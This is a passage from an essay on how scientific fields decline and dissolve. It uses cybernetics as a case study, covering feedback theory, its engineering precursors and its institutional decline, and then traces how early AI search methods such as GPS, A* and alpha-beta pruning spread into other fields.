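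They found that concepts introduced in 2009 typically spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than those introduced in 1980, apparently in part because scientists now describe their discoveries in more specialised language. A recent idea that has spread little beyond its original field may therefore be ordinary for its time, but look like a failure when compared with an idea from forty years ago. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing subfields of the same age in the same calendar year.

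Whole fields can be compared in a similar way. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (Dias, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) compares how often 20,000 common words appear in the abstracts of different fields, and scores each pair of fields from 0 for identical usage to 1 for no overlap. Across 225 specialties, fields that were further apart in language also tended to be further apart in citations, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The two measures can still diverge in particular cases, and they should for an absorbed field, because its vocabulary would move closer to the host's even as the host stopped citing it. On average, fields grew neither closer nor further apart in language over about three decades, so a marked convergence between one pair would stand out. It would not show which field had borrowed from the other, and there might be no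 convergence if the host had renamed what it took.

Some methods spread as software. Agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals, are used in several branches of biology. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) reports that citations and shared authors connect those branches less than chance would predict. It calls both measures a simplification and suggests also looking at mentions of software. Such mentions could show that groups use the same tool even if they never cite each other.

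### What a normal decline looks like

A field's decline is evidence of failure only if it differs from what usually happens to fields as they age. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) covers 1.46 million papers on the preprint server arXiv, where authors label each paper with one or more of 175 subject tags. The study treats each tag as a field and measures its share of all papers posted each year.

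Of the 72 fields that could be analysed, 66 passed a test for a good fit to a single type of curve, the Gumbel distribution, in which a field's share at time t is proportional to exp(−u − exp(−u)). Here u = (t − α)/β, where α is the time of the peak and β is the width of the curve. The share climbs quickly and then declines more slowly.

The table shows this calculation for an invented field with a β of five years. The last column adjusts for the growth of the whole archive, which doubled in size every six years.

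| Years from peak share | Share, as a percentage of its peak | Papers a year, as a percentage of the number at peak share |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1% | less than 1% |
| −5 | 49% | 27% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| +5 | 69% | 123% |
| +10 | 32% | 102% |
| +15 | 13% | 73% |
| +20 | 5% | 49% |

Ten years after the peak, the field publishes as many papers as it did at the peak, but it has lost two thirds of its share because other fields have grown faster. Somebody who looked only at the share might wrongly conclude that researchers were leaving.

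Singh and colleagues found that a field's earliest papers averaged two authors and came from people who had worked in many fields, while its latest papers averaged 4.5 authors and came from specialists. Papers drew the most citations in the adoption stage, before the field peaked. Later work normally draws fewer citations and comes from a narrower group, so these changes are weak evidence that a field has failed.

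These curves describe only fields that had begun to decline, because the researchers required a single peak at least three years before their data ended and left out fields that had revived. The 72 tagged fields also include large, established subjects such as materials science, which has plainly neither failed nor dissolved. The curve is most useful as a baseline. If a field falls much faster than its rise would suggest, the decline needs further explanation, such as a refutation or a sudden loss of funding.

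### Three endings compared

These studies did not classify their topics and fields as absorbed, refuted or abandoned. The patterns below are predictions based on how the measures work, and real fields will often show a mix of them.

| Measure | Absorbed | Refuted | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to founding work | Fall, perhaps after a long rise | Fall, sometimes abruptly, with some critical citations left over | Fall, quickly or slowly |
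| Mentions of its distinctive phrases | Hold steady or grow, unless host fields rename the idea | Fall, and those that remain are critical or historical | Fall along with citations |
| Chance that a paper mentioning it cites the source | Falls | Stays fairly level, since critics usually cite what they reject | Stays fairly level |
| Distance between the work and its users | Grows before citations fall | Often stays short, but may be long if outsiders test the claim | Usually stays short |
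| The field's share of papers | Declines as work moves to host fields | May drop faster than the usual curve | Depends on why people left |

The best sign of absorption is a falling chance of citation while mentions grow in distant fields. If only the chance of citation falls, the remaining members of a shrinking field may have stopped citing a source they all know. If mentions spread widely without any sign of the method itself, the host fields may have taken only the word, which would be co-optation.

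Refuted and abandoned fields are much harder to tell apart, because both lose citations and mentions together. Distinguishing them requires reading their last papers. A refuted field should leave failed replications or arguments against its claims, whereas an abandoned one may leave unfunded grant applications and unanswered questions. Even then, later researchers may revive abandoned work, as they did with Merton's focused interviews.

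## Cybernetics and feedback: who had the idea and who carried it

Counts of citations and mentions can show that a host field uses an idea, but they are poor evidence of where the field got it. For example, engineers, biologists and sociologists all use feedback, and cyberneticians made it the centre of their science, but engineers had a working theory of it before cybernetics had a name.

### How negative feedback works

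A system has feedback when some of its output affects its input. The feedback is negative when it opposes the change that caused it. The governor on a steam engine works this way. Two balls spin with the engine, and when it runs too fast, they swing outward and partly close the steam valve. When it runs too slowly, the balls drop and let in more steam.

An electronic amplifier shows the same thing in numbers. Suppose an amplifier multiplies its input by A, which engineers call its gain. A designer takes a fraction β of the output and subtracts it from the input. If the input is x and the output is y, the amplifier now receives x − βy, so y = A(x − βy). Solving for y/x gives:

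closed-loop gain = A/(1 + Aβ)

Let β be 0.01. If A is 100,000, the closed-loop gain is 100,000/1,001, or 99.90. If the amplifier deteriorates and A halves to 50,000, the closed-loop gain is 50,000/501, or 99.80, which is only a tenth of one per cent lower. Whenever Aβ is large, the closed-loop gain is close to 1/β, so it depends almost entirely on β, which a designer can set with a few stable components.

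Feedback reduces the gain, here by a factor of about 1,000. Telephone companies accepted this because a long line needs many amplifiers in a row and their errors multiply. In a chain of 100 of these amplifiers, halving A in every one weakens the final signal by only about 10%, whereas without feedback it would halve the signal 100 times, leaving practically nothing.

Feedback can also make a system unstable. A signal takes time to travel around the loop, and if it comes back half a cycle late, subtracting it amounts to adding it. The circuit may then oscillate by itself, just as a badly adjusted governor makes an engine surge and slow. Much of feedback theory is about preventing this.

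### Engineers before Wiener

People have built feedback devices since ancient Greece, where some regulated the water level in a tank. James Watt's steam governor of 1788 was the first to come into wide use. Mindell's dissertation on the history of control engineering, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), notes that Watt did not think of the governor as a feedback mechanism, although later engineers who improved it did.

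Much of the mathematics of feedback was published before Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948. "On Governors", by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, analysed in 1868 when a governor settles down. Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived the negative feedback amplifier in 1927 and described it in print in 1934. His colleague Harry Nyquist published a general test for stability in 1932. At MIT, Harold Hazen published a theory of servomechanisms in 1934 (a servomechanism moves a heavy load, such as a gun, to follow a weak signal). Hendrik Bode, also at Bell, worked out in 1940 how much feedback a designer can safely use.

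Mindell traces four American groups that worked on control between 1916 and 1940: the Navy's gunnery bureau and its contractors, the Sperry company, Bell Laboratories, and MIT's electrical engineers. Each had its own idea of a "system", and so its own understanding of feedback and stability. After 1940, the National Defense Research Committee brought the groups together by recruiting their members to supervise wartime research on aiming guns.

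Wiener worked for the same committee on a device to predict the path of an aircraft. According to Haigh's (2003) review of *Between Human and Machine*, the book based on Mindell's dissertation, the design was far too complicated to use during the war, and the committee dropped it for simpler methods that worked as well. That decision is weak evidence against Wiener's theory, because the committee wanted results at once. In 1943 it also declined to fund ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, which the Army then paid for.

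In his memoirs Wiener claimed credit for "transferring the whole theory of the servomechanism bodily to communication engineering". The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because communication engineers such as Black, Nyquist and Bode had already been working on feedback for two decades. It is more plausible if Wiener meant his own statistical methods for separating a signal from noise and predicting its future course. Mindell adds that Wiener rarely cited any work on feedback between Maxwell's paper and the end of the war. Cyberneticians often complain that later fields forgot them, but Wiener himself left out many of his predecessors. The American Society for Cybernetics does acknowledge, in its history of the field, that much of the research on feedback and closed loops had recently come from communications engineering.

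Haigh concludes that engineers developed their own versions of cybernetic ideas independently of Wiener and apparently went on using them. He asks why historians should care about cybernetics, and suggests treating it as "an intellectual marketing tool and cultural phenomenon".

On Mindell's evidence, ideas moved mainly from electrical engineering into cybernetics. This corrects a common picture of how cybernetics ended, which Umpleby (2008) repeats in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* when he writes that Wiener's cybernetics "became part of electrical engineering". Control engineers who rarely use the word "cybernetics" have mostly kept a method they already had, so their work is poor evidence that anyone absorbed the field.

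### What cybernetics added

Haigh's question has a better answer outside engineering. In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which used feedback to explain how a creature or a machine can steer towards a goal. Philosophers had long worried that purposes seem to make the future cause the present, since a cat runs now because of a mouse it will catch later. Wiener and his colleagues replaced the future event with a present signal. They called behaviour purposeful if it aims at a goal, and teleological if the system's remaining distance from the goal also controls what it does next.

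Drack and Pouvreau (2015), in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, set out the paper's classification. It first separates active behaviour, whose energy comes from inside the object, from passive behaviour. It then divides active behaviour by whether it has a purpose, purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback, and behaviour with feedback by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba that follows a moving source does not predict the source's path, while a cat runs to where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone.

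The comparison between animals and machines also suggested a mechanism for a medical symptom. A person reaching for a pencil keeps correcting the hand's position according to the distance left, and a ship's steering engine corrects its course in the same way. Both systems can overshoot and oscillate, a problem engineers already understood. Wiener linked it to purpose tremor, a shaking that appears when patients with damage to the cerebellum reach for something.

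Some engineers had similar ideas. George Philbrick, who worked for the wartime committee, wrote in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment and use the error to cancel itself. But this was two years after the 1943 paper, and Wiener had worked for the same committee, so Philbrick may not have reached the idea independently.

The idea found an audience at a series of conferences in New York, which the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for between 1946 and 1953. McCulloch chaired them, and Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann met psychiatrists, physiologists and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson there. They sometimes disagreed. When the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described a machine that restored its own balance after a disturbance, Bigelow replied that it "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what".

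Ashby also saw that feedback alone was not enough. Two parts that affect each other form one loop, but four parts that each affect the other three form 20, and nobody can understand the whole system by studying those loops one at a time. In his 1956 textbook, Ashby instead described a machine by its possible states and the rules for moving between them, and showed that the same parts behave differently when connected differently. His theory was more general than the engineers had needed for their amplifiers.

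Biologists had some of its ideas before cybernetics existed. The physiologist Walter Cannon, drawing on the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, had described homeostasis, the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy was meanwhile developing a general theory of systems from a different starting point, the living organism that constantly exchanges material with its surroundings. He valued cybernetics but thought it too narrow to be such a theory.

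Psychology and the social sciences took the idea of feedback furthest from engineering. An article in Inside Higher Ed describes Bateson's analysis of Alcoholics Anonymous as a self-regulating system. In his account, the alcoholic is stuck in a loop of trying to prove his power over the bottle, and the group is a more adaptive system than his personality. Therapists began to view families in a similar way, and psychologists around William Powers built a theory of behaviour on control loops. Haigh thinks that cybernetics worked largely as metaphor in such fields. Bateson's analysis supports this view, since nobody measures the gain of the loop it describes.

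### How the field came apart

The first break came in computing. According to Umpleby, people who wanted to understand the brain and people who wanted to write useful programs parted ways at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth and had little to do with each other afterwards. In a review of Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment*, Peters repeats John McCarthy's statement that the conference's organisers invented the term "artificial intelligence" to distinguish their work from cybernetics. The new field had its own methods and soon had its own funding.

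American cybernetics got one late boost from the Cold War. Soviet officials funded the subject generously because some thought it could help run a planned economy. American officials began to fear a "cybernetics gap". In 1964 a Washington luncheon club, with members from the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and computer companies, founded the American Society for Cybernetics.

The leading American research centre was the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which the engineer Heinz von Foerster opened in January 1958. Its researchers built devices such as the Numarete, which counted the objects in front of it using a network of simple artificial neurons working in parallel. *A Brief History of the BCL* (Müller, 2000) reproduces the laboratory's list of sponsors, in which 17 of the 25 entries are from the armed forces. The military never used anything the laboratory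 made. From about 1970 the Mansfield Amendment restricted military research money to projects with direct military applications, and the last military grant on the list ended in September 1972.

Von Foerster looked for other sponsors. He proposed a database that ordinary people could question in everyday language from terminals near where they lived and worked. A physiologist, a computer specialist and a social scientist each criticized the plan from the perspective of their own field, and another reviewer called it "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". Von Foerster asked to retire in 1974, and the laboratory closed two years later. Müller cites a report that within ten years nobody at the university remembered the laboratory.

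The American Society for Cybernetics was also in trouble. It lost a dispute with the publisher of its journal, held no meetings in the late 1970s, and had a rival for a few years. Even after the two groups reunited, it usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 its members decided to focus almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, which studies the observer as part of the system, and membership fell to about 100.

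There were very few university programmes in the subject, according to *Cybernetics and Systems Science in Academics* (Joslyn and Heylighen, 1992). Umpleby, who took his doctorate at Illinois and later presided over the society, says that the few in the United States usually closed when their founders retired or died.

The decline appeared later in library catalogues. *The rise and fall of Cybernetics* (Mary Powers, 1984) traces the subject through the Dewey decimal system. Cybernetics entered in 1958 as a note under information and communication theories. By 1965 it had its own heading within communication, with artificial intelligence and information theory beneath it. It was most prominent in 1979, when the broader heading became "Cybernetics and Related Disciplines". In the revision due in 1985, artificial intelligence moved to the computing section and cybernetics became one subdivision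 of systems theory.

By 1979 the Illinois laboratory had already closed and the society was not meeting. A library heading is a poor way to date a field's decline, because librarians classify books, which appear years after the research. The headings are better evidence of how outsiders grouped the subject. Powers points out that no edition linked cybernetics to automatic control engineering, whose books stood in a different part of the library.

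### Why it declined

Kline's book is the fullest history of American cybernetics. According to Auerbach's (2017) summary of the book in *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, the field faded because its leaders died, the next generation had less sympathy for it, and artificial intelligence took its place in computer science. The deaths alone cannot explain much, since every field loses its founders, but they mattered because so few universities were training successors.

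Umpleby thinks that cybernetics may never have come together. Its members stayed in their home disciplines and never agreed on fundamentals, so each group developed its own language and methods. In 1968 Mead similarly recalled hoping for a common language between disciplines and complained that "the whole thing fragmented". But disagreement about fundamentals does not always destroy a field, since sociologists and psychologists disagree about theirs and still have departments. In a literature review, *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, Schramm (2005) holds that cybernetics did have a core programme, almost a paradigm of its own, but still failed to win lasting professorships. He thinks the usual models of how disciplines form cannot explain this.

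In *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010), the sociologist Andrew Pickering stresses that the British cyberneticians did much of their early work outside universities, partly as a hobby, and often reached recruits through popular books and chance meetings. That helps to explain the lack of successors in Britain. It fits the American case less well, since Wiener was at MIT and von Foerster had a laboratory, a salary and more than a decade of military grants.

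Funding explains the end of that laboratory better than the end of the field. The break with artificial intelligence came more than ten years before the Mansfield Amendment, and artificial intelligence also depended heavily on government money. But cybernetics was unusually vulnerable because it had few departments to support it when grants ran out.

The engineer Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948, the same year as Wiener's book, and the two men drew on much of the same wartime work. Shannon asked only how much uncertainty a message removes and ignored what the message means. Auerbach argues that information theory outlasted cybernetics mainly because engineers could apply its technical framework anywhere, whereas Wiener's legacy was not tied to any particular set of equations. Control theory fits the same pattern, since it survived and had both equations and a place in engineering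 departments.

Joslyn and Heylighen, who are sympathetic to cybernetics, reach a similar conclusion. They say researchers in the newer fields worked on specific applications, while cyberneticians stubbornly tried to build theories that covered every domain and were hard to test on concrete problems. Mary Powers was harsher, telling the society's own annual meeting that many cyberneticians had learned control theory from each other, and so had learned a version that was 30 or 40 years old.

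These explanations fit together if the useful parts of cybernetics already belonged to established fields. An engineer could work on control and a physiologist on regulation without leaving their departments. Only the general theory was unique to cybernetics, and it was the hardest part to test, teach or fund. The field then lost the computing researchers who might have brought it students when it split early from artificial intelligence.

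### What dissolved and what did not

Shalizi writes in *Cybernetics* that the field "seems to have dissolved into the others". He credits it with helping to start cognitive science and with spreading about a dozen ideas and pieces of applied mathematics. He argues that cybernetics, as a study of all possible machines, becomes the same thing as the mathematics of dynamics or computation, which other people already study. The remnants he lists are the prefix "cyber", a good deal of loose theorising in the social sciences and an inward-looking branch of systems theory.

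In 2021 he doubted whether the useful ideas had spread everywhere they applied, even the simple one that control needs a working feedback channel. He gave no example, but a company might collect thousands of complaints and call them feedback, although nobody who reads them has the power to change anything. If such cases are common, the field's vocabulary has spread more widely than its most basic lesson.

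Others deny that cybernetics ended. In *"Getting Started" Guide to Cybernetics* (2013), Pangaro says that it never became a popular discipline and that its concepts "seeped into many other disciplines". He reports growing interest since about 2000, which he attributes partly to the failure of artificial intelligence to produce intelligent machines. That reason already looked weak in 2017, when Auerbach wrote about programs that had mastered Go. But Auerbach saw their success as support for Wiener, who had modelled minds as creatures with bodies in an environment, over those who had modelled them as abstract reasoning systems. Pangaro had warned against that kind of claim because he thought much of the modern work on neural networks belonged to the philosophical tradition of artificial intelligence.

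Some institutions still use the name cybernetics. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has a Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society, and the International Sociological Association has a group for socio-cybernetics. *The new cybernetics*, from the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics, sets out a plan to "reappraise and refit cybernetics for the 21st century". The school studies machines that sense their surroundings and act on them, such as drones and driverless cars, together with the people and environments around them. It was still posting research news in November 2025.

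So cybernetics has not completely dissolved, although a school that sets out to adapt a subject for a new century is reviving it more than continuing it.

### A test for credit

Suppose a historian has established that a host field uses an idea. The dissolved field deserves credit for that use only to the extent that its existence made a difference. In a formula:

credit = uptake − counterfactual uptake

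Uptake is how much the host uses the idea, and counterfactual uptake is how much it would have used the idea if the dissolved field had never existed. The historian has to subtract the second from the first separately for each idea and each host. The following numbers are invented.

| Idea and host field | Specialists who use it | Specialists who would have used it anyway | Credit to cybernetics |
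|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in control engineering | 95% | 94% | 1 point |
| Feedback in physiology | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Feedback in family therapy | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

In this example, cybernetics contributed least to the host field that uses feedback most. Adding up the last column would be misleading because the host fields differ in size, and therapists and engineers mean different things by "feedback".

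How much credit cybernetics gets also depends on the period counted. Suppose that 500 physiologists a year used the idea from 1950 onward, and that without cybernetics the same number would have started in 1960. By 1990 there would be 20,000 physiologist-years of use, of which 15,000 would have happened anyway. Cybernetics would get credit for the other 5,000, a quarter of the total. A historian who looked only at 1990 would give it no credit, because 500 physiologists would have been using the idea that year with or without cybernetics.

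A field can deserve blame as well as credit for how an idea spread. Mary Powers's complaint suggests that social scientists learned an outdated control theory from cyberneticians. If so, without cybernetics some of them might have learned a better one from engineers. A field can also make an idea unfashionable, so that researchers avoid it because they don't want to be associated with the field.

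Merton's work on multiple discovery shows why counterfactual uptake is often high. In the early 1960s he argued that most important discoveries are made by two or more people working independently. He thought this was true even of many discoveries with a single known author, because rivals abandon their own work on a result once they see it in print. Great scientists still mattered, he thought, because each made many discoveries that would otherwise have taken many different people.

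Merton's argument also shows that the test gives almost no credit to either of two people who independently make the same discovery. Removing one of them changes little, even though the discovery would be lost if both were removed. The same is true of two fields. The test therefore measures how much difference a field made, which is what a funder needs to know, but it is a bad way to award prizes because it does not measure how clever or original the field's members were.

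### Evidence about what would have happened

Nobody can observe how people would have taken up these ideas without cybernetics, because cybernetics did exist. A historian who favours a field can imagine that its ideas would otherwise have taken fifty years to appear, and a critic can imagine five. This rules out precise figures like those in the table, but three kinds of evidence can still make some estimates much more reasonable than others.

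Inventors are the best evidence if they worked independently. The engineers in Mindell's history did, since most of their work on feedback came before Wiener's and continued without it. It is less clear whether they all had the same idea, because the four groups understood stability and control differently. A historian who defines "feedback" broadly will therefore count more inventors than one who means a theory that covers both machines and people. Credit for even that theory is contested, since Haigh attributes to the wartime laboratories a new understanding of control in which mechanical, electronic and human parts were equivalent.

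In 1940, three years before Wiener's paper with Rosenblueth and Bigelow, Ashby explained adaptation in animals in terms of stable equilibrium and the loops that restore it. This reduces the credit due to Wiener but not the credit due to cybernetics, because Ashby became one of its main figures, and without the field he would have had a much smaller audience.

Dates can rule out a source, since a host field cannot have taken an idea from a field that did not yet exist. Umpleby counts the line from Alan Turing to computer science as one of the four traditions of cybernetics, but Turing published his mathematical description of a computer in 1936, before cybernetics existed. Economists could already find the idea of self-regulating markets in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* of 1776. An idea that a host field adopted later still need not have come from cybernetics. Therapists who began to draw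 feedback loops after 1948, for example, may have learned the idea from Bertalanffy's theory of systems, which spread at about the same time.

A host field's references can show how an idea reached it. After von Foerster retired, he moved to California, where he joined a circle of family therapists at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto through his connection with Bateson. Management consultants took up his ideas later. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made several of them central to his theory of social systems, including von Foerster's account of the observer. The dates, personal contacts and acknowledgements are all consistent with this route, and no other obvious source offered the same combination of ideas. Cybernetics probably deserves more credit for these ideas than for anything in control engineering.

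That credit doesn't show whether the ideas are good. Auerbach dismisses the related work of the biologist Humberto Maturana, who collaborated with von Foerster, as "flaky metaphysics". If he is right, the clearest influence of cybernetics was partly harmful. Defenders would answer that therapists and sociologists found the ideas useful for their own purposes, and that a test borrowed from physics or engineering would miss this.

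Missing references are harder to interpret. Umpleby says that researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, reinvented key ideas of cybernetics and rarely refer to it. If they did reinvent them, counterfactual uptake was high and cybernetics deserves little credit. But in the same article he also says that the institute's simulation methods build on ideas about self-organising systems that cyberneticians discussed at conferences in the early 1960s. In that case, the ideas may have reached Santa Fe through teachers, textbooks or software, and the missing references would be a case of obliteration. To decide between the two accounts, a historian would have to find out what the first Santa Fe researchers had read and who had taught them.

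## Early AI search: methods that spread and a goal that was not met

The computing researchers who parted from the cyberneticians in 1956 soon developed a more specific theory of intelligence, that people and machines solve problems by searching through possible solutions in a sensible order. Programmers now use these search methods widely, but the programs of the time never achieved the general intelligence that the leading researchers expected. Search was an agenda within artificial intelligence, which kept its own name, so we need to judge the methods and the goal separately.

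### Why search looked like intelligence

In the mid-1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs in formal logic. Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), appeared about 1957, and Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated 30 December 1958. With GPS, they tried to separate general methods of problem solving from the facts of any one task. *Allen Newell*, a tribute published by the National Academies Press, credits GPS with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

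Many early AI search methods were heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but may fail. Newell had learned about heuristics as a physics student through the mathematician George Polya, author of *How to Solve It*. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Newell took every class Polya taught.

The fullest statement of the theory came later, in Newell and Simon's prize lecture *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). The lecture defines a problem as a test that recognises solutions together with a generator that produces candidates. Solving the problem means generating a candidate that passes the test. This is difficult because the number of candidates grows exponentially. If each one leads to B others, there are B^D after D steps, so ten choices at each step give a million possibilities after six steps and a hundred billion billion after twenty.

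On this view, intelligence means choosing well what to try next, and searching a lot is a sign of ignorance. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time sometimes explored a million.

GPS chose its next step by means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal, found a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. To solve 7x + 3 = 2x + 18, for example, a program using this method compares the equation with the goal form, "x = a number". It removes the 2x on the right by subtracting 2x from both sides, which gives 5x + 3 = 18. It then removes the 3 on the left by subtracting 3 from both sides, which gives 5x = 15, and divides by 5 to get x = 3. The program never has to back up here, because each difference can be removed by an obvious operation.

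In most problems, the useful operation may not be available yet. When it wasn't, GPS set a subgoal of making it available. For example, a traveller who wants to be in another country needs a flight, which requires being at the airport, which requires a taxi, and so on, down to something the traveller can do immediately.

Newell and Simon derived many of these mechanisms from transcripts of people who thought aloud while solving problems, so GPS was a theory of the human mind as well as a program. Pamela McCorduck recalls in her memoir *This Could Be Important* that the two early programs worked well enough to confirm an old belief that reasoning was the glory of human intelligence. If reasoning was the hardest part of intelligence, a program that reasoned was already much of the way to being intelligent.

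By 1976 the theory consisted of two hypotheses. The first was that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and modifies structures made of symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The second was that such systems solve problems by heuristic search. Newell and Simon presented both as claims that evidence could refute.

### The forecasts of 1958

On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to plan such things as production and transport. His talk, written with Newell, was published the following year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) include four forecasts for the next ten years. The first three were that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred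 it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs.

Simon and Newell admitted that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". But they also announced that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and predicted, without giving a date, that these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future".

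Some listeners had doubts from the start. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had seen articles on the chess program behind the first forecast and recalls laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

### A* and the shortest route

Few people use GPS directly today. The methods from this period that spread furthest are narrower. One of the best known is A*, which finds the shortest path through a network. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael described it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). They wanted to combine mathematicians' methods, which were guaranteed to find the best path but were often slow, with AI researchers' heuristics, which were fast but had no such guarantee.

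For each place n that the program might visit next, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. The program always continues from the place with the lowest f, and stops when that place is the goal.

Suppose a driver wants to get from town S to town T. One route is 40 km to A and then 50 km to T. The other is 30 km to B, 40 km to C and 60 km to T. The program uses the straight-line distance to T as h, because it can measure that on a map and no road is shorter.

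| Next town | Road distance from S (g) | Straight line to T (h) | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 km | 45 km | 85 km |
| B | 30 km | 75 km | 105 km |

B is closer to S, but A has the lower f, so the program continues from A and reaches T after 90 km. Any route through B must be at least 105 km long, so the program stops without checking the roads beyond B. If h were 0 everywhere, the program would continue from B, A and C before it returned the same route.

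The guarantee holds if h(n) is never greater than the true remaining distance. Some place on the best route is then always waiting with an f no higher than the shortest distance, so the program will pick it before it accepts a longer route. If h is too high, the guarantee fails. If the estimate for A were 100 km instead of 45, A's f would be 140, and the program would go through B and C and stop at T after 130 km without having tried the 90 km route.

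Hart and colleagues also proved that, ties aside, any other method that guarantees the best path from the same information must examine at least every place that A* examines. This result requires the estimates to be consistent, which means that h cannot fall from one place to another by more than the travel distance between them. Estimates of 8 km at one town and 1 km at another 6 km away would be inconsistent, because travelling through the second town gives an estimated total of only 7 km from the first.

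Hart and colleagues knew that calculating a good estimate also takes time. For a goal 3 km east and 4 km north, the straight-line distance is 5 km. Half the sum of the two distances, 3.5 km, is quicker to calculate and also never overestimates, but it guides the search less well. The full sum, 7 km, may overestimate, so the program may miss the best route, although it will often finish sooner. On a game map where characters move only along rows and columns, the full sum never overestimates, so it is the natural choice.

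### Alpha-beta pruning

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses every second move, so a program cannot just search for a path to victory. Instead, it looks ahead a fixed number of moves, scores the positions at the end, and works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for them. Alpha-beta pruning gives the same answer as the full calculation but skips many of the positions.

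Suppose a program has examined its first possible move and found that the opponent's best reply leaves it with a score of 5. It turns to its second move and finds that one reply leaves it with 3. The second move is therefore worth at most 3, so the program can reject it without examining the opponent's other replies.

With 10 possible moves per turn, a search six moves deep has 10⁶, or 1,000,000, final positions. In the best case, alpha-beta has to examine only 1,999 of them. Proving that the program can secure at least a certain score requires one good move at each of its three turns and all ten replies at each of the opponent's three, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 positions. Proving that it cannot get more requires all ten of its own moves at each turn and one good reply to each, which gives another 1,000. The position reached by best play on both sides is counted twice, so the total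 is 1,999. Chess averages about 35 moves per turn, for which the same calculation gives 85,749 positions instead of about 1.8 billion.

The best case requires the program to examine the strongest moves first. If it always examines the weakest first, it may save nothing. Much of the later research therefore focused on ordering moves, and good programs searched trees within about 50% of the smallest possible size.

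Early chess programmers missed alpha-beta pruning, though it seems obvious in hindsight. Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes the AI researcher John McCarthy, who observed that people prune this way when they play, yet Alan Turing and Claude Shannon were among those who overlooked it. Chess programs used it after about 1958, and the Soviet mathematician Alexander Brudno described it in 1963.

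### What came from elsewhere

Part of A* was invented outside AI. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published a shortest-path method in 1959 that behaves like A* with the estimate h set to 0. Hart and colleagues do not name him, but they credit an essentially identical method to George Minty, which they learned of from a review in an operations research journal. By the test used for cybernetics, AI researchers deserve more credit for adding the estimate, and for proving when A* still finds a shortest path with it, than for shortest-path search.

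Operations researchers also had a method similar to pruning, now called branch and bound. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published it in 1960 for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to buy. It splits the possibilities into groups and calculates the lowest cost that any member of a group could have. If that is more than the cost of the best solution found so far, the program discards the whole group. A* and alpha-beta also use bounds to avoid work, and the three methods appeared within about ten years of each other. Newell and Simon later remarked that researchers seemed to have repeatedly reinvented several of their own field's search techniques.

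Given this overlap, programmers would probably have had good search methods without the AI agenda, though perhaps later and in a less general form. The word "host" also fits operations research imperfectly, because ideas moved from operations research to AI before any moved back.

### Where the methods went

Route finding was the original example for A*, but a navigation service that covers a continent now needs more than the 1968 method. Engineers calculate shortcuts between major junctions in advance, then search a much smaller network, sometimes with an estimate of the remaining distance as in A*. Video game programmers use A* more directly, to move characters around obstacles. Many learned it from a tutorial or a software library.

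Researchers adopted means-ends analysis in planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nilsson described STRIPS, a planner for a robot called Shakey. STRIPS used the method much as GPS had. Later planners often search forwards instead, and calculate their own estimates of the distance to the goal by solving an easier version of the problem, for instance one in which no action undoes the effects of an earlier one.

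Newell and Simon complained in 1976 that search programs used information gained at one point in a search only at that point, and so kept rediscovering the same facts. Satisfiability solvers, which look for true-or-false values that make a large logical formula true, now record the reason for every dead end and use it to rule out similar ones elsewhere. Chip designers use these solvers to check circuits. Their basic search procedure came from logicians and mathematicians in the early 1960s, while AI researchers worked on ways of learning from dead ends in the 1970s, so here too AI shares the credit with other fields.

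List processing, a by-product of this work, may have spread even further. It lets a program build and rearrange its data while it runs. Newell, Shaw and Simon helped to introduce it through a series of programming languages that they developed from 1956 onwards to write their programs. McCarthy's more elegant Lisp soon replaced those languages. List processing is now so common that programmers seldom think of it as a product of AI.

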